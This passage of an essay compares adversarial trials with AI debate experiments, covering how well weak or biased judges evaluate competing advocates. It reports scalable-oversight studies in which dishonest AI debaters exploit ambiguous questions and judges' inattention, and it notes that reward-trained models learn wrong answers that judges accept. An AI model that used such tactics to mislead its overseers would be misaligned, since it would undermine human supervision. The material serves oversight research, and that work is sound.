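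Courts also restrict advocates, for much the same purpose. U.S. federal appeals courts normally limit a party's main brief to 13,000 words, and trial judges can limit the time for evidence and argument. Professional rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements to the court or to tell a jury that they personally believe a witness. A judge can exclude evidence that is much more likely to mislead the jury than to inform it. If advocates respond to incentives as the critic did, rules about honesty will work only as well as the court can detect and punish violations. That is fairly easy when a lawyer invents a quotation, but much harder when a lawyer asks an honest witness a misleading question.

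The fact-finder also has to act on the rules. In early tests by Khan and colleagues, AI judges believed debaters just as readily when the software had marked their quotations as unverified. The marks made a difference only after the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions to stress them. Jurors may likewise need more than an instruction from the judge to disregard a remark.

Length limits in court also stop a rich party from overwhelming a poor one with paperwork. Khan and colleagues limited the length of debaters' arguments for a similar reason. When they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments won more often, and the researchers worried that they were measuring length instead of skill. But a length limit does not make advocates equal. Even with the same limit, some debaters in the tournament beat others by wide margins.

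## Weak and strong judges

A skilled advocate can win with a false case only if the judge fails to notice or understand something, so the harm from unequal advocates depends partly on who is deciding. Critics of juries have long worried about this in technical cases. In 1901 Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, pointed out that jurors need experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, but need that same knowledge to choose between two experts who disagree. Defenders of adversarial trials can reply that jurors don't have to find the flaw in an expert's reasoning if the other side's expert will show it to them.

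That reply depends on the contest between advocates making up for a fact-finder's limited ability. Economists have worked out when this could happen, and several debate experiments used judges of different ability, so a rough test is possible.

### Judges who trust too easily

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), the economists Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They considered parties with verifiable information, which they can withhold but not falsify.

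Suppose a driver admits injuring a pedestrian, and the court only has to set the compensation. A medical report puts the pedestrian's loss at $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, and the court initially considers the five figures equally likely. Only the pedestrian's lawyer has the report, and she can show it to the court or withhold it.

A skeptical court assumes that a lawyer who hides a report has a bad one. She will produce a report that shows a $50,000 loss, so a missing report means the loss is $40,000 at most. She will then produce a $40,000 report too, because otherwise the court will assume the loss is smaller. The same argument applies to $30,000 and then $20,000. A court that sees no report therefore awards $10,000, and the award is correct in all five cases, from $10,000 to $50,000, even though the court heard only one side.

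A naive court infers nothing from a missing report and awards the average loss, $30,000. The plaintiff's lawyer therefore hides the two lowest reports, and the court overpays in both cases. But if the driver's lawyer also has the report, he will produce it whenever the loss is below $30,000, and the plaintiff's lawyer will produce it whenever the loss is above. The court then gets all five cases right, even though it still infers nothing from a missing report.

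Skepticism works only if the court knows that a report exists and which decision the lawyer wants. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between the parties. For a decision-maker who is neither, competition is generally not enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Roughly, whenever the court is about to make a mistake, at least one party must prefer the correct decision and be able to prove that it is correct. The driver and the pedestrian might both be happy to blame a faulty signal and let the city pay. If the maintenance log shows that the signal worked, neither will produce the log, and a naive court won't ask for it.

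Ordinary people seem closer to the naive court than to the skeptical one. Esponda and Vespa (2015), in *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, gave subjects a laboratory task that was easy for anyone who understood that the information shown was a biased selection. Essentially none fully corrected for the bias, although their choices were far from random. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, cite evidence that many consumers stay too confident about a product's quality when the seller discloses nothing about it.

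### Juries that are biased as well

A jury may also arrive with a prejudice. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil trial in which each side pays to produce statistical evidence and the jury sees only a selection of it. The jury starts out biased and mistakes the selection for a random sample, but it still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

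An invented example shows how this can happen. Residents sue a company whose landfill has contaminated some of the wells in a district. The company will pay $100,000 times the share of wells the jury believes are contaminated. Testing a well costs $100. The residents show the jury only contaminated samples, and the company shows only clean ones.

If 70 percent of the wells are contaminated, the residents need about 1.4 tests to find a contaminated one, at an average cost of $143. The company needs about 3.3 tests to find a clean one, at a cost of $333. Favorable evidence is cheaper for the side that the facts favor. Each side keeps testing until another favorable sample would cost more than it is worth. If the jury has seen *R* contaminated samples and *C* clean ones, its estimate is *R*/(*R* + *C*), and the two sides stop when

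100,000 × *C*/(*R* + *C*)² = 100/0.7 (residents)

100,000 × *R*/(*R* + *C*)² = 100/0.3 (company)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *R*/*C* = 0.7/0.3, so the jury's estimate is exactly 70 percent. With these figures, the residents show 147 contaminated samples and the company shows 63 clean ones.

If the jury trusts the company and begins as if it had already seen 40 clean samples, the company saves money by showing 23 instead of 63, and the estimate is still 70 percent. If the jury begins as if it had seen 100 clean samples, the company has no reason to test anything. The residents show about 165 contaminated samples, and the jury settles on 62 percent. The jury's bias still affects the estimate in this case because only the residents are producing evidence.

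The result also depends on equal costs. If each test cost the residents twice as much as it cost the company, the jury's estimate would fall to about 54 percent, a version of Findley's complaint about poor defendants. In a later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000), Kobayashi and Froeb weighed the parties' better information against an official's neutrality and found that neither system was always better.

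### Judges who misread the evidence

The juries in these examples are naive about evidence they have not seen, but they understand the evidence they are shown. They can read a medical report and tell a clean sample from a contaminated one. Hand, by contrast, worried about jurors who have all the evidence and cannot tell what it means.

*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models this second kind of weakness. Everyone in its model has the same evidence, and the parties compete by offering interpretations of it. Its example is a merger trial in which each side's economist builds a model to predict prices after the merger. The tribunal has to decide which model is more credible, although it could not have built either.

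If the court can always tell which interpretation fits the evidence better, both sides have to offer the best one, because any exaggeration would lose to a more accurate rival. A court that makes mistakes leaves room to exaggerate. Let *a* be the probability of the evidence if the plaintiff's interpretation is right, and *b* its probability if the defendant's is right. The plaintiff then wins with probability

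*a*^λ / (*a*^λ + *b*^λ)

where λ measures how well the court can compare the two. Suppose the plaintiff's interpretation fits four times as well as the defendant's. With λ = 2, the plaintiff wins 94 percent of the time. With λ = 1, which corresponds to Bayes' rule for a court that begins with no preference, the figure is 80 percent. It falls to 67 percent with λ = 0.5, and with λ = 0 the court is tossing a coin.

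A party facing a court like this will accept a somewhat lower chance of winning in return for a larger award. Both sides therefore move away from the best interpretation, and on average the court's decisions favor whichever side has the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing interpretations or has more evidence.

How much an opponent helps weak judges should depend on why they are weak. An opponent should help them most if they are merely too trusting, and least if they cannot follow the evidence. In the first case, a skeptical judge should need an opponent less.

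### Results by judge

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used four AI judges of different strength. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered without advocates.

| Judge | Questions with a hidden source | Questions without hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
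| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The results for Gemma 7B contradict the idea that debate helps the weakest judges most. When the source was hidden from Gemma, the debaters could still quote from it, and software checked their quotes. Gemma still did no better than when it saw only the question and the two answers. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the debates.

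On questions without hidden text, the debaters had little to tell Gemini 1.5 Pro because it could already work out whatever they could, and one of them was always arguing for a wrong answer. The two judges in between are the best test of whether weaker judges can supervise stronger advocates, and they gained little or nothing. GPT-3.5's improvement had a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence given how many comparisons the researchers made.

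Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates without hidden text that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Half were logic puzzles, in which the judge has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of statements. In 11 of those 12 debates, the judge had made an error of logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, as defenders of adversarial trials would expect, but the judge had failed to make use of it.

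The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and the errors were more varied. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two more, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. Lawyers do both, and knowing more about the subject would not necessarily protect a juror from either.

Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 judge the same debates about stories the judges could not read. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge, was more accurate than the others whether the debaters were weak or strong. It also distinguished more sharply between good and poor debaters, so having better arguments helped an advocate more when it was the judge.

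To compare judges who start from different levels, they calculated how much of the possible improvement each protocol delivered:

(accuracy with the protocol − accuracy with no advocate) / (accuracy with the full story − accuracy with no advocate)

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, debate achieved about 60 percent of the possible improvement. Debate's lead over consultancy grew as the judges became more capable. If strong judges differed from weak ones only in being more skeptical, the lead should have shrunk, because a skeptical judge needs an opposing debater less.

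GPT-4 Turbo judged debates between copies of itself, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in the Kenton experiments, but debate helped GPT-4 Turbo a great deal because it had not read the story. An able judge who doesn't know the facts can gain much more from opposing advocates than one who does.

Human judges did better than AI judges under every protocol, and debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the stories, but expected them to be right at least 89 percent of the time. By the same formula, debate gave human judges between 70 and 97 percent of the possible improvement.

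One comparison gives some support to the idea that an opponent protects trusting judges. The second advocate helped the AI judges more than it helped people. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that Khan's AI judge accepted about nine consultants in ten. People did much better with a consultant, so they had less to gain from an opponent. Both kinds of weakness therefore seem real, but debate seems to make up only for trusting too easily.

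AI judges also had faults that more evidence would not fix. The order of the answers often swayed them, GPT-3.5 most of all. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reversed its decision when the order changed, and was more than 98 percent confident both times. Human judges were less confident in debate than their accuracy justified, but their confidence was still a useful guide to whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues set aside human judgments made with less than 75 percent confidence, about two-thirds of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94 percent of them. A criminal court does something similar when it acquits because the jury is unsure.

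### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI models that are more capable than their judges. Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that a judge labels correct. The model therefore learns to give more wrong answers like the ones the judge accepts, whereas it only misses a reward when the judge rejects a right answer.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic improves these labels. Their judges could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so they faced Hand's difficulty rather than a shortage of facts. For each judge, the table shows how often it could solve the problems alone, how much the critic improved its score for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and how often it checked the solution for itself.

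| Advocates and judge | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs: Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Programs: gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Programs: Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
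| Puzzles: Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

(The rates of checking come from transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.)

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight of its puzzles, which require working out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. It still gained as much from the critic as a judge that could solve two-thirds of its programming problems. When the critic names a square that the proposed rule gets wrong, the judge only has to check that square. A programming critic can similarly name an input on which the program fails. A judge that can't solve a problem can therefore still benefit from a critic, provided it can check what the critic points out.

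The two judges that gained nothing checked less once a critic was present. Their critics were also only about as good as the judges at recognizing a correct solution. Because these problems occurred together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general ability.

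Where the critic helped, it did so mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Wrongful acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. If the prosecutor's case is the proposed solution and the defense lawyer is the critic, this would mean fewer wrongful convictions with little increase in wrongful acquittals.

But unlike defense lawyers, these critics were free to agree with the solution. The judges who gained also did only about as well as the critic, ending up within about three points of its score. This looks more like getting a second opinion than hearing an opponent. It gives some support to having the court appoint a neutral expert, which Froeb and colleagues describe as probably the most common proposal for reforming American trials. The difficulty is finding an expert who is both neutral and better than the court at recognizing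 the right answer.

### What this means for juries

The economists' models assume that the decision-maker understands the evidence once somebody produces it, and the weakest judges do not. The debates in which the source was hidden from the judge largely met the models' other conditions. The advocates' interests were completely opposed, both had the full text, and software verified their quotations. On the logic puzzles, even a fairly strong judge failed to use a correct rebuttal, which put it in the position of a noisy court, where an extreme interpretation may win.

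Results from weak AI judges such as Gemma 7B may not apply to jurors, because Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained from debate in experiments where weaker AI models mostly did not. Khan's human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, but they were answering questions about short stories, and anyone who can read can understand a decisive passage in a story. On the unfamiliar scientific topics that Carro and colleagues used, people still chose the wrong answer about two times in five after a debate. Opposing advocates may therefore help a jury decide what happened at a crossing but do little for a jury that cannot follow the engineering.

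Practice might help, at least for fact-finders who are already fairly able. When Khan and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo a few earlier debates with the correct answers, its accuracy rose by six points, but GPT-3.5 did not improve. GPT-3.5 improved only after training on 569 examples from debates between people, also with the correct answers, which brought it up to Claude 2.1's level. Training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse. Jurors and court judges can't easily get this kind of practice, because jurors usually decide only one case and a court judge may hear thousands without learning which decisions were right.

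Lawyers and experts can make a tribunal's task easier by raising objections that it can check. Suppose one economist in a merger trial predicts that prices will rise by 10 percent. The other side's economist could say that the model misrepresents consumer demand, but the tribunal would then have to decide which expert to believe. If she instead points out that the same model predicted a 10 percent rise after an earlier merger, and that prices fell, the tribunal can look up the prices.

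## Judges with prior beliefs, and panels of judges

A tribunal that has already decided a merger will raise prices may not check what happened after the last one. Lon Fuller thought a lone investigator was especially prone to this tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar," and he defended opposing advocates as the remedy. For example, an official who reads in the traffic-light file that a young man was driving home late at night may recognize a kind of case he has seen many times. He then asks questions that fit that kind of case and gives more weight to the answers that match it. Fuller argued that the fact-finder keeps both explanations open for longer if a prosecutor and a defense lawyer each present a case.

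### A tavern brawl, with one speaker or two

Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this claim in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). College students had to decide whether a man who used force in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defense. The researchers first led half of the students to expect guilt by reading them a series of cases, most of which involved unlawful force.

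All the students then heard the same fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was lawful and half that it was unlawful. In one version, one person read all fifty. In the other, a student at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging statements and a student at a table marked "defense" read the favorable ones. Any difference in the decisions therefore had to come from who was speaking.

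Students with no planted expectation decided much the same way in both versions. Those who expected guilt convicted more often when one person read everything. Damaska writes in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* that the gap was widest partway through, when the students had heard only the statements against the defendant. Someone listening to a speaker labeled "prosecution" knows that another side is coming and has a reason to wait before deciding. In a 1977 review of the research, Diamond and Zeisel similarly suggested that listeners discount what partisans say because they expect them to slant the facts, but are less critical of a single presenter who seems balanced.

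Damaska did not think the experiment had measured truth-finding. The researchers had not specified a correct verdict, so the students who resisted their own prior expectation may have been the ones who got it wrong. If 75 of 100 such defendants are guilty and the evidence in every case is evenly balanced, convicting everyone would produce 75 correct verdicts. Tossing a coin would produce only 50, but it would cut wrongful convictions from 25 to about 12. Damaska also noted that the students apparently took every statement as true, which made the exercise more like hearing closing arguments than weighing evidence.

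The experiment also did not include the kind of investigator Fuller worried about. The students only listened, whereas Damaska notes that a continental judge forms a theory from the file before questioning anyone. Diamond and Zeisel also noted that students may not decide cases as other adults do, and that the inquisitorial procedures in this group's experiments were sometimes parodies of real European courts, where lawyers for both sides take part. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker went on to study the search for evidence. Their 1972 result supports the claim that people are slower to convict on an expectation of guilt when they know the speakers are partisans, which is narrower than Fuller's claim.

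Adversarial procedure may also create bias in lawyers while reducing it in the fact-finder. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing a partisan role leads legal actors to interpret the evidence in favor of their side.

### Claims about COVID-19

The early AI debate experiments could not test Fuller's claim, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which judges had no opinion, such as why a fictional spy sold ammunition to two Cubans. But jurors have views about police officers, insurance companies and young men who drive at night. It is hard to design an experiment that includes such views, because the subjects people have the strongest opinions about, such as politics, often have no agreed answer to score judges against.

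*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The researchers recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. The judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions, and answered again. The table shows how often they were right in the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

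| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptical ones. The advantage for skeptics was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two groups, so it is unclear whether debate helps skeptics less.

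The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so skepticism about the pandemic hardly affected how well people initially judged these claims. The researchers had picked difficult claims, and someone who rightly believes that masks work can still be wrong about how well a homemade cloth mask compares with a surgical one. The study therefore tests how firmly people hold a particular answer better than it tests how they overcome a deep prejudice.

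Judges switched answers in about 60 percent of the sessions in which a consultant argued against their first answer. They switched 75 percent of the time when the consultant was right and 51 percent of the time when the consultant was wrong. Fuller worried that fact-finders would stick to their first impressions, but many of these judges gave up a correct first answer too easily.

Confident judges who began with the right answer were less likely to end up wrong after a debate than after a consultancy. Among those who began with at least 70 percent confidence, 13.1 percent were wrong after a debate and 26.7 percent after a consultancy. Debate did not do better with confident judges who began with the wrong answer. It corrected 33.3 percent of them, while consultancy corrected 41.9 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

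### Trusting a source that is usually right

A fact-finder may also have a prior belief about the source of the evidence, for example that police officers usually arrest the right person. Recchia and colleagues gave people a belief of this kind by telling them that an AI model was usually right. These people gave their own answers to questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, before they questioned the model.

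People who went straight to questioning the model raised their odds on its preferred answer about fivefold on average, while those who first read its arguments for both answers raised them about threefold. The model was right three times out of four, so someone who knew only that should raise their odds threefold. Reading both arguments made people less deferential, but both groups were still less accurate than the model. Those who read the arguments were right 73 percent of the time and those who didn't were right 69 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

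In the second study, the 106 people who checked the model's answers online spent about 20 minutes on each of 48 questions. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by the model. Where the model was wrong, experts thought that at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. People with the list were right 73 percent of the time and people without it 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. The study did not test whether an opponent trying to show that the model was wrong would have helped more than the list did.

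### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the most thorough test so far, five experiments with a total of 507 people. They recorded each person's beliefs in advance and kept the number who started with a true belief roughly equal to the number who started with a false one.

One of the ten topics was supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether humans had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, restricting an existing market. The false one was that it funded early research and lost interest after deciding such flights were not viable. In the debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. The other replied that a government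 cannot ban something that doesn't exist.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Gave up a right answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it partly reflects a low starting point, since the debate group began ten points behind the consultancy group. The final nine-point gap between the groups could be due to chance.

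The last two rows are more informative, and they match the COVID-19 results. After a consultancy, people gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. After a debate, they rarely gave up right answers, but they corrected wrong ones no more often than after a consultancy. In both studies, debate helped mainly by keeping people who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. Fuller hoped that opposing advocates would prevent a mistaken first impression from deciding the case, but in this experiment about two-thirds of the people who started with the wrong answer still had it at the end.

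Among people who began with the false general belief, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent. This gain was large but not statistically significant on its own, and their accuracy was still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Among people with the true general belief, accuracy rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 in debate. High confidence after a debate was a useful but unreliable sign that someone was right, since one in four people who were at least 85 percent confident was wrong. Some of the errors may have come from the statements themselves, which Carro and colleagues wrote without having an outside expert check them.

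In another of the five experiments, 89 people read a debate on one point and then answered a question about a different point within the same topic. Of these, 58.4 percent answered correctly. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carried over to the second point, but the margin of error puts the figure anywhere from 49 to 67 percent, so the participants may have been guessing.

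### AI judges told what to believe

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. When given no instructions about what to believe, most of the larger models already knew the answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Accuracy changed little for three other large models.

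The researchers created judges with false beliefs by instructing models to hold them. Debate then affected the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to believe the false general statement, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. The instructions asked the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may only have been playing the role it was assigned, so these results are weak evidence about prejudiced jurors.

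In the COVID-19 study, the researchers gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, education, politics and pandemic beliefs and had it decide the same claims. After debates, it agreed with that judge 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when it had no description of the judge. A lawyer who tested arguments on simulated jurors built this way would learn little about how real jurors might differ from one another.

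The smallest models also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Gemma-3-4B, with no assigned belief, was right 67.7 percent of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3 percent when it came second. The students in the tavern-brawl experiment instead gave more weight to whoever spoke last. Researchers can cancel out such a bias by running every debate in both orders, but courts cannot because their rules usually fix the order. The defense speaks last in the continental procedure that Damaska describes, while the prosecution does in American federal criminal trials. If jurors favor the last speaker, a fixed order helps the same side in every case.

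### Groups of three

Nearly all debate experiments use one judge at a time, but a jury is a group. Carro and colleagues therefore sorted people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members had never met, and worked out how each group would have voted. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result for people under any of the protocols. However, after the debate, weighted voting was correct for only two more of the 72 groups than majority voting.

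Gains of almost 20 points make voting look more powerful than it was. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how a majority vote magnifies whatever tendency its members have. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

This probability is higher than *p* when *p* is above one-half and lower when *p* is below it. The people in these groups became 13 points more accurate on average after reading the debates. If their accuracy rose from 46 to 59 percent (the starting figure is a guess), majorities would be right 44 percent of the time before the debates and 63 percent after under the formula, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found. Voting therefore seems to have magnified what each person learned from the debate.

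It also magnified shared mistakes. After the debate, groups in which most members had started with the true general belief voted correctly 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.7 percent for groups in which most had started with the false one. This difference is about twice the improvement from the debate, which fits the trial lawyers' maxim, quoted by Carro and colleagues, that cases are won or lost in jury selection. Adding more members who shared the false belief would probably have made those groups less accurate.

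### Discussion and the pull of the majority

In a separate experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the question in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Of the 127 participants, 80 were right after reading the debate and 79 were right after the discussion, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Consultancy had also raised confidence without improving accuracy.

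The AI panels suggest how discussion can go wrong. Carro and colleagues made panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and told two of them to hold one belief and the third to hold the opposite. During discussion, minority judges changed their answers 25.1 percent of the time and majority judges 8.2 percent. When the panel had to reach agreement, the minority's rate rose to 53.8 percent.

Judges in the minority sometimes switched to the majority's answer whether or not it was right. Those who began with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while those who began with the wrong answer adopted the correct one 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. Correct minorities switched more often even though they had been slightly more confident than mistaken ones, but the gap was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected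 for the number of tests they had run.

This pattern also reversed in mixed panels, which combined different models with varied backgrounds. In mixed panels of seven, correct minorities gave in to the majority 11.1 percent of the time and mistaken ones 27.8 percent. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but slightly lowered the accuracy of uniform panels of seven. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they could not tell which change made the difference.

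American juries face a similar pressure, since they must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Kalven and Zeisel concluded in *The American Jury* that the side with a majority on the first vote nearly always wins. If the AI results carry over, this is most worrying when jurors have similar backgrounds and share a mistaken assumption, which is a reason to draw juries from a wide range of people. It may also be worth having jurors write down their opinions before anyone speaks, so that a lone dissenter at least knows what they thought before hearing the others.

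The results are much weaker evidence against requiring unanimity. Requiring uniform panels of three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, but Carro and colleagues counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong. About 4 percent of panels failed to agree, which could explain most of the drop. In a criminal court, a jury that cannot agree does not convict, and the prosecutor decides whether to try the case again. Many people would consider that the right outcome when the evidence leaves one juror unconvinced.

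A few minutes of online chat also do not show that jury deliberation is useless. Everyone in the human groups had just read the same short debate, so they had little to remind each other of. After a three-week trial, one juror may remember that the pedestrian admitted the sun was in his eyes when the other eleven have forgotten it.

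## Who looks for the evidence and what they disclose

A jury can discuss only the evidence that somebody found and then chose to present. In the AI debates about short stories, both advocates had the complete text from the start, could read it with little effort, and could not hide passages from each other. In the traffic-light case, someone has to track down the bus driver who saw that the light was red. Much of the dispute between adversarial and inquisitorial procedure is about who should look for such witnesses, and whether a lawyer who finds one may keep quiet about it. The debate experiments provide little evidence on either question, but economists and psychologists have studied both, using mathematical models and experiments in which people had to pay for facts.

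### One investigator or two

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the best-known economic argument for opposing advocates. It begins with a lone investigator, who has a reason to stop searching early because evidence for one side can cancel out evidence for the other.

In an invented example, a car has hit a pedestrian, and the court can make the driver pay for the whole loss, leave the pedestrian to bear it, or split it equally. There may be a witness who saw the driver run the light, and another who saw the pedestrian step out without looking. Searching for each witness costs $300 and succeeds one time in four. If only one witness turns up, the court decides against the party that witness blames. If both or neither turn up, it splits the loss.

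In the model, nobody can check how hard an investigator looked, so the reward can depend only on what the court decides. Suppose the pedestrian's lawyer earns a fee only if the driver has to pay everything. She wins if she finds her witness and the driver's lawyer does not find his, which happens 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 of the time. A fee of $1,600 earns her $300 on average, just enough to cover the search. The same is true of the driver's lawyer, so the two lawyers cost $600 on average.

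Suppose one investigator has to look for both witnesses and earns $1,600 whenever the court does not split the loss. If she makes both searches, she finds exactly one witness 3/8 of the time, so she earns $600 on average and spends $600. If she makes only one search, she earns $400 on average and spends $300. She will therefore make only one, because a second witness would offset the first and lose her the fee. The fee has to rise to $2,400 before she has reason to make both searches, and her average pay is then $900, which is 50% more than the two lawyers cost.

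If she can look for witnesses one at a time, no fee of this kind works. Once she has a witness against the driver, finding one against the pedestrian would only lose her the fee. Paying her more for a split would keep her looking, but then she could collect the money without looking at all.

The argument also applies to an official who cares about the right answer rather than a fee. Stephenson's *Information Acquisition* (2011) explains that such an official has less reason to investigate thoroughly because she knows the evidence may conflict, in which case she would decide much as she would have without it. Appointing a second neutral official may not help, because each can leave the work to the other. Opposing lawyers cannot leave the work to each other, because the other side's evidence hurts them.

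### Where the argument is weaker

The advocates' advantage depends heavily on the assumption that the court cannot pay for evidence directly. If it could pay $1,200 for each witness found, a single investigator would make both searches for an average of $600, and two advocates would be no cheaper. Real officials also earn salaries that do not depend on the verdict, and they have other reasons to be thorough. The German judges Bohlander described kept taking evidence to avoid being reversed on appeal.

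*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) extends the model to let evidence turn up at different times. If the pedestrian's lawyer finds her witness early, the driver's lawyer can hope for a split at best, and he will stop looking if he is paid only for an outright win. To keep both lawyers searching, a split has to pay half as much as a win. Litigants already have stakes like these, because a split saves the driver half of what he would otherwise pay. But a lawyer who is paid for a split can sometimes collect the fee without doing any work, so advocates cost more than in the original model. The paper finds that it is cheaper to let one side search first and then set the other side's reward according to what the first one found, but this takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

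Stephenson adds that advocates may suppress useful evidence, duplicate each other's work or fabricate evidence. They may also fail to search at all when two pieces of evidence are useful only together. Suppose a traffic signal's log records when the light turned red, a shop's camera shows when the car reached the crossing, and the court will split the loss unless it has both. If only the driver's lawyer can get the log and only the pedestrian's lawyer can get the video, neither has much reason to pay for evidence that is useless unless the opponent produces the other piece. A single official might well get both. The problem should be less common where each lawyer can get both pieces.

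Searching and disclosing can also conflict. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2008) modeled an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion. The more the two disagree, the harder the adviser looks for evidence, and the less of it he reveals. Che and Kartik concluded that the decision-maker should still choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little.

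### Law students who paid for facts

A year after the tavern-brawl experiment on bias, Lind and colleagues used a very similar case to test whether partisans search harder. In this experiment, 104 first-year law students played the attorneys. They had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter with points they believed would affect their pay, and each fact cost more than the last.

Half of the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on a favorable verdict. The experimenters told the others, who were neutral, to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters also controlled what the students found, so that 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts favored a given side.

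Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When a quarter of the facts favored their side, partisans bought an average of 27.5 facts against another partisan and 24.5 against a neutral opponent, compared with 21.5 and 19.0 for neutral students in the same position. When the facts were balanced or favorable, the two groups did not differ significantly.

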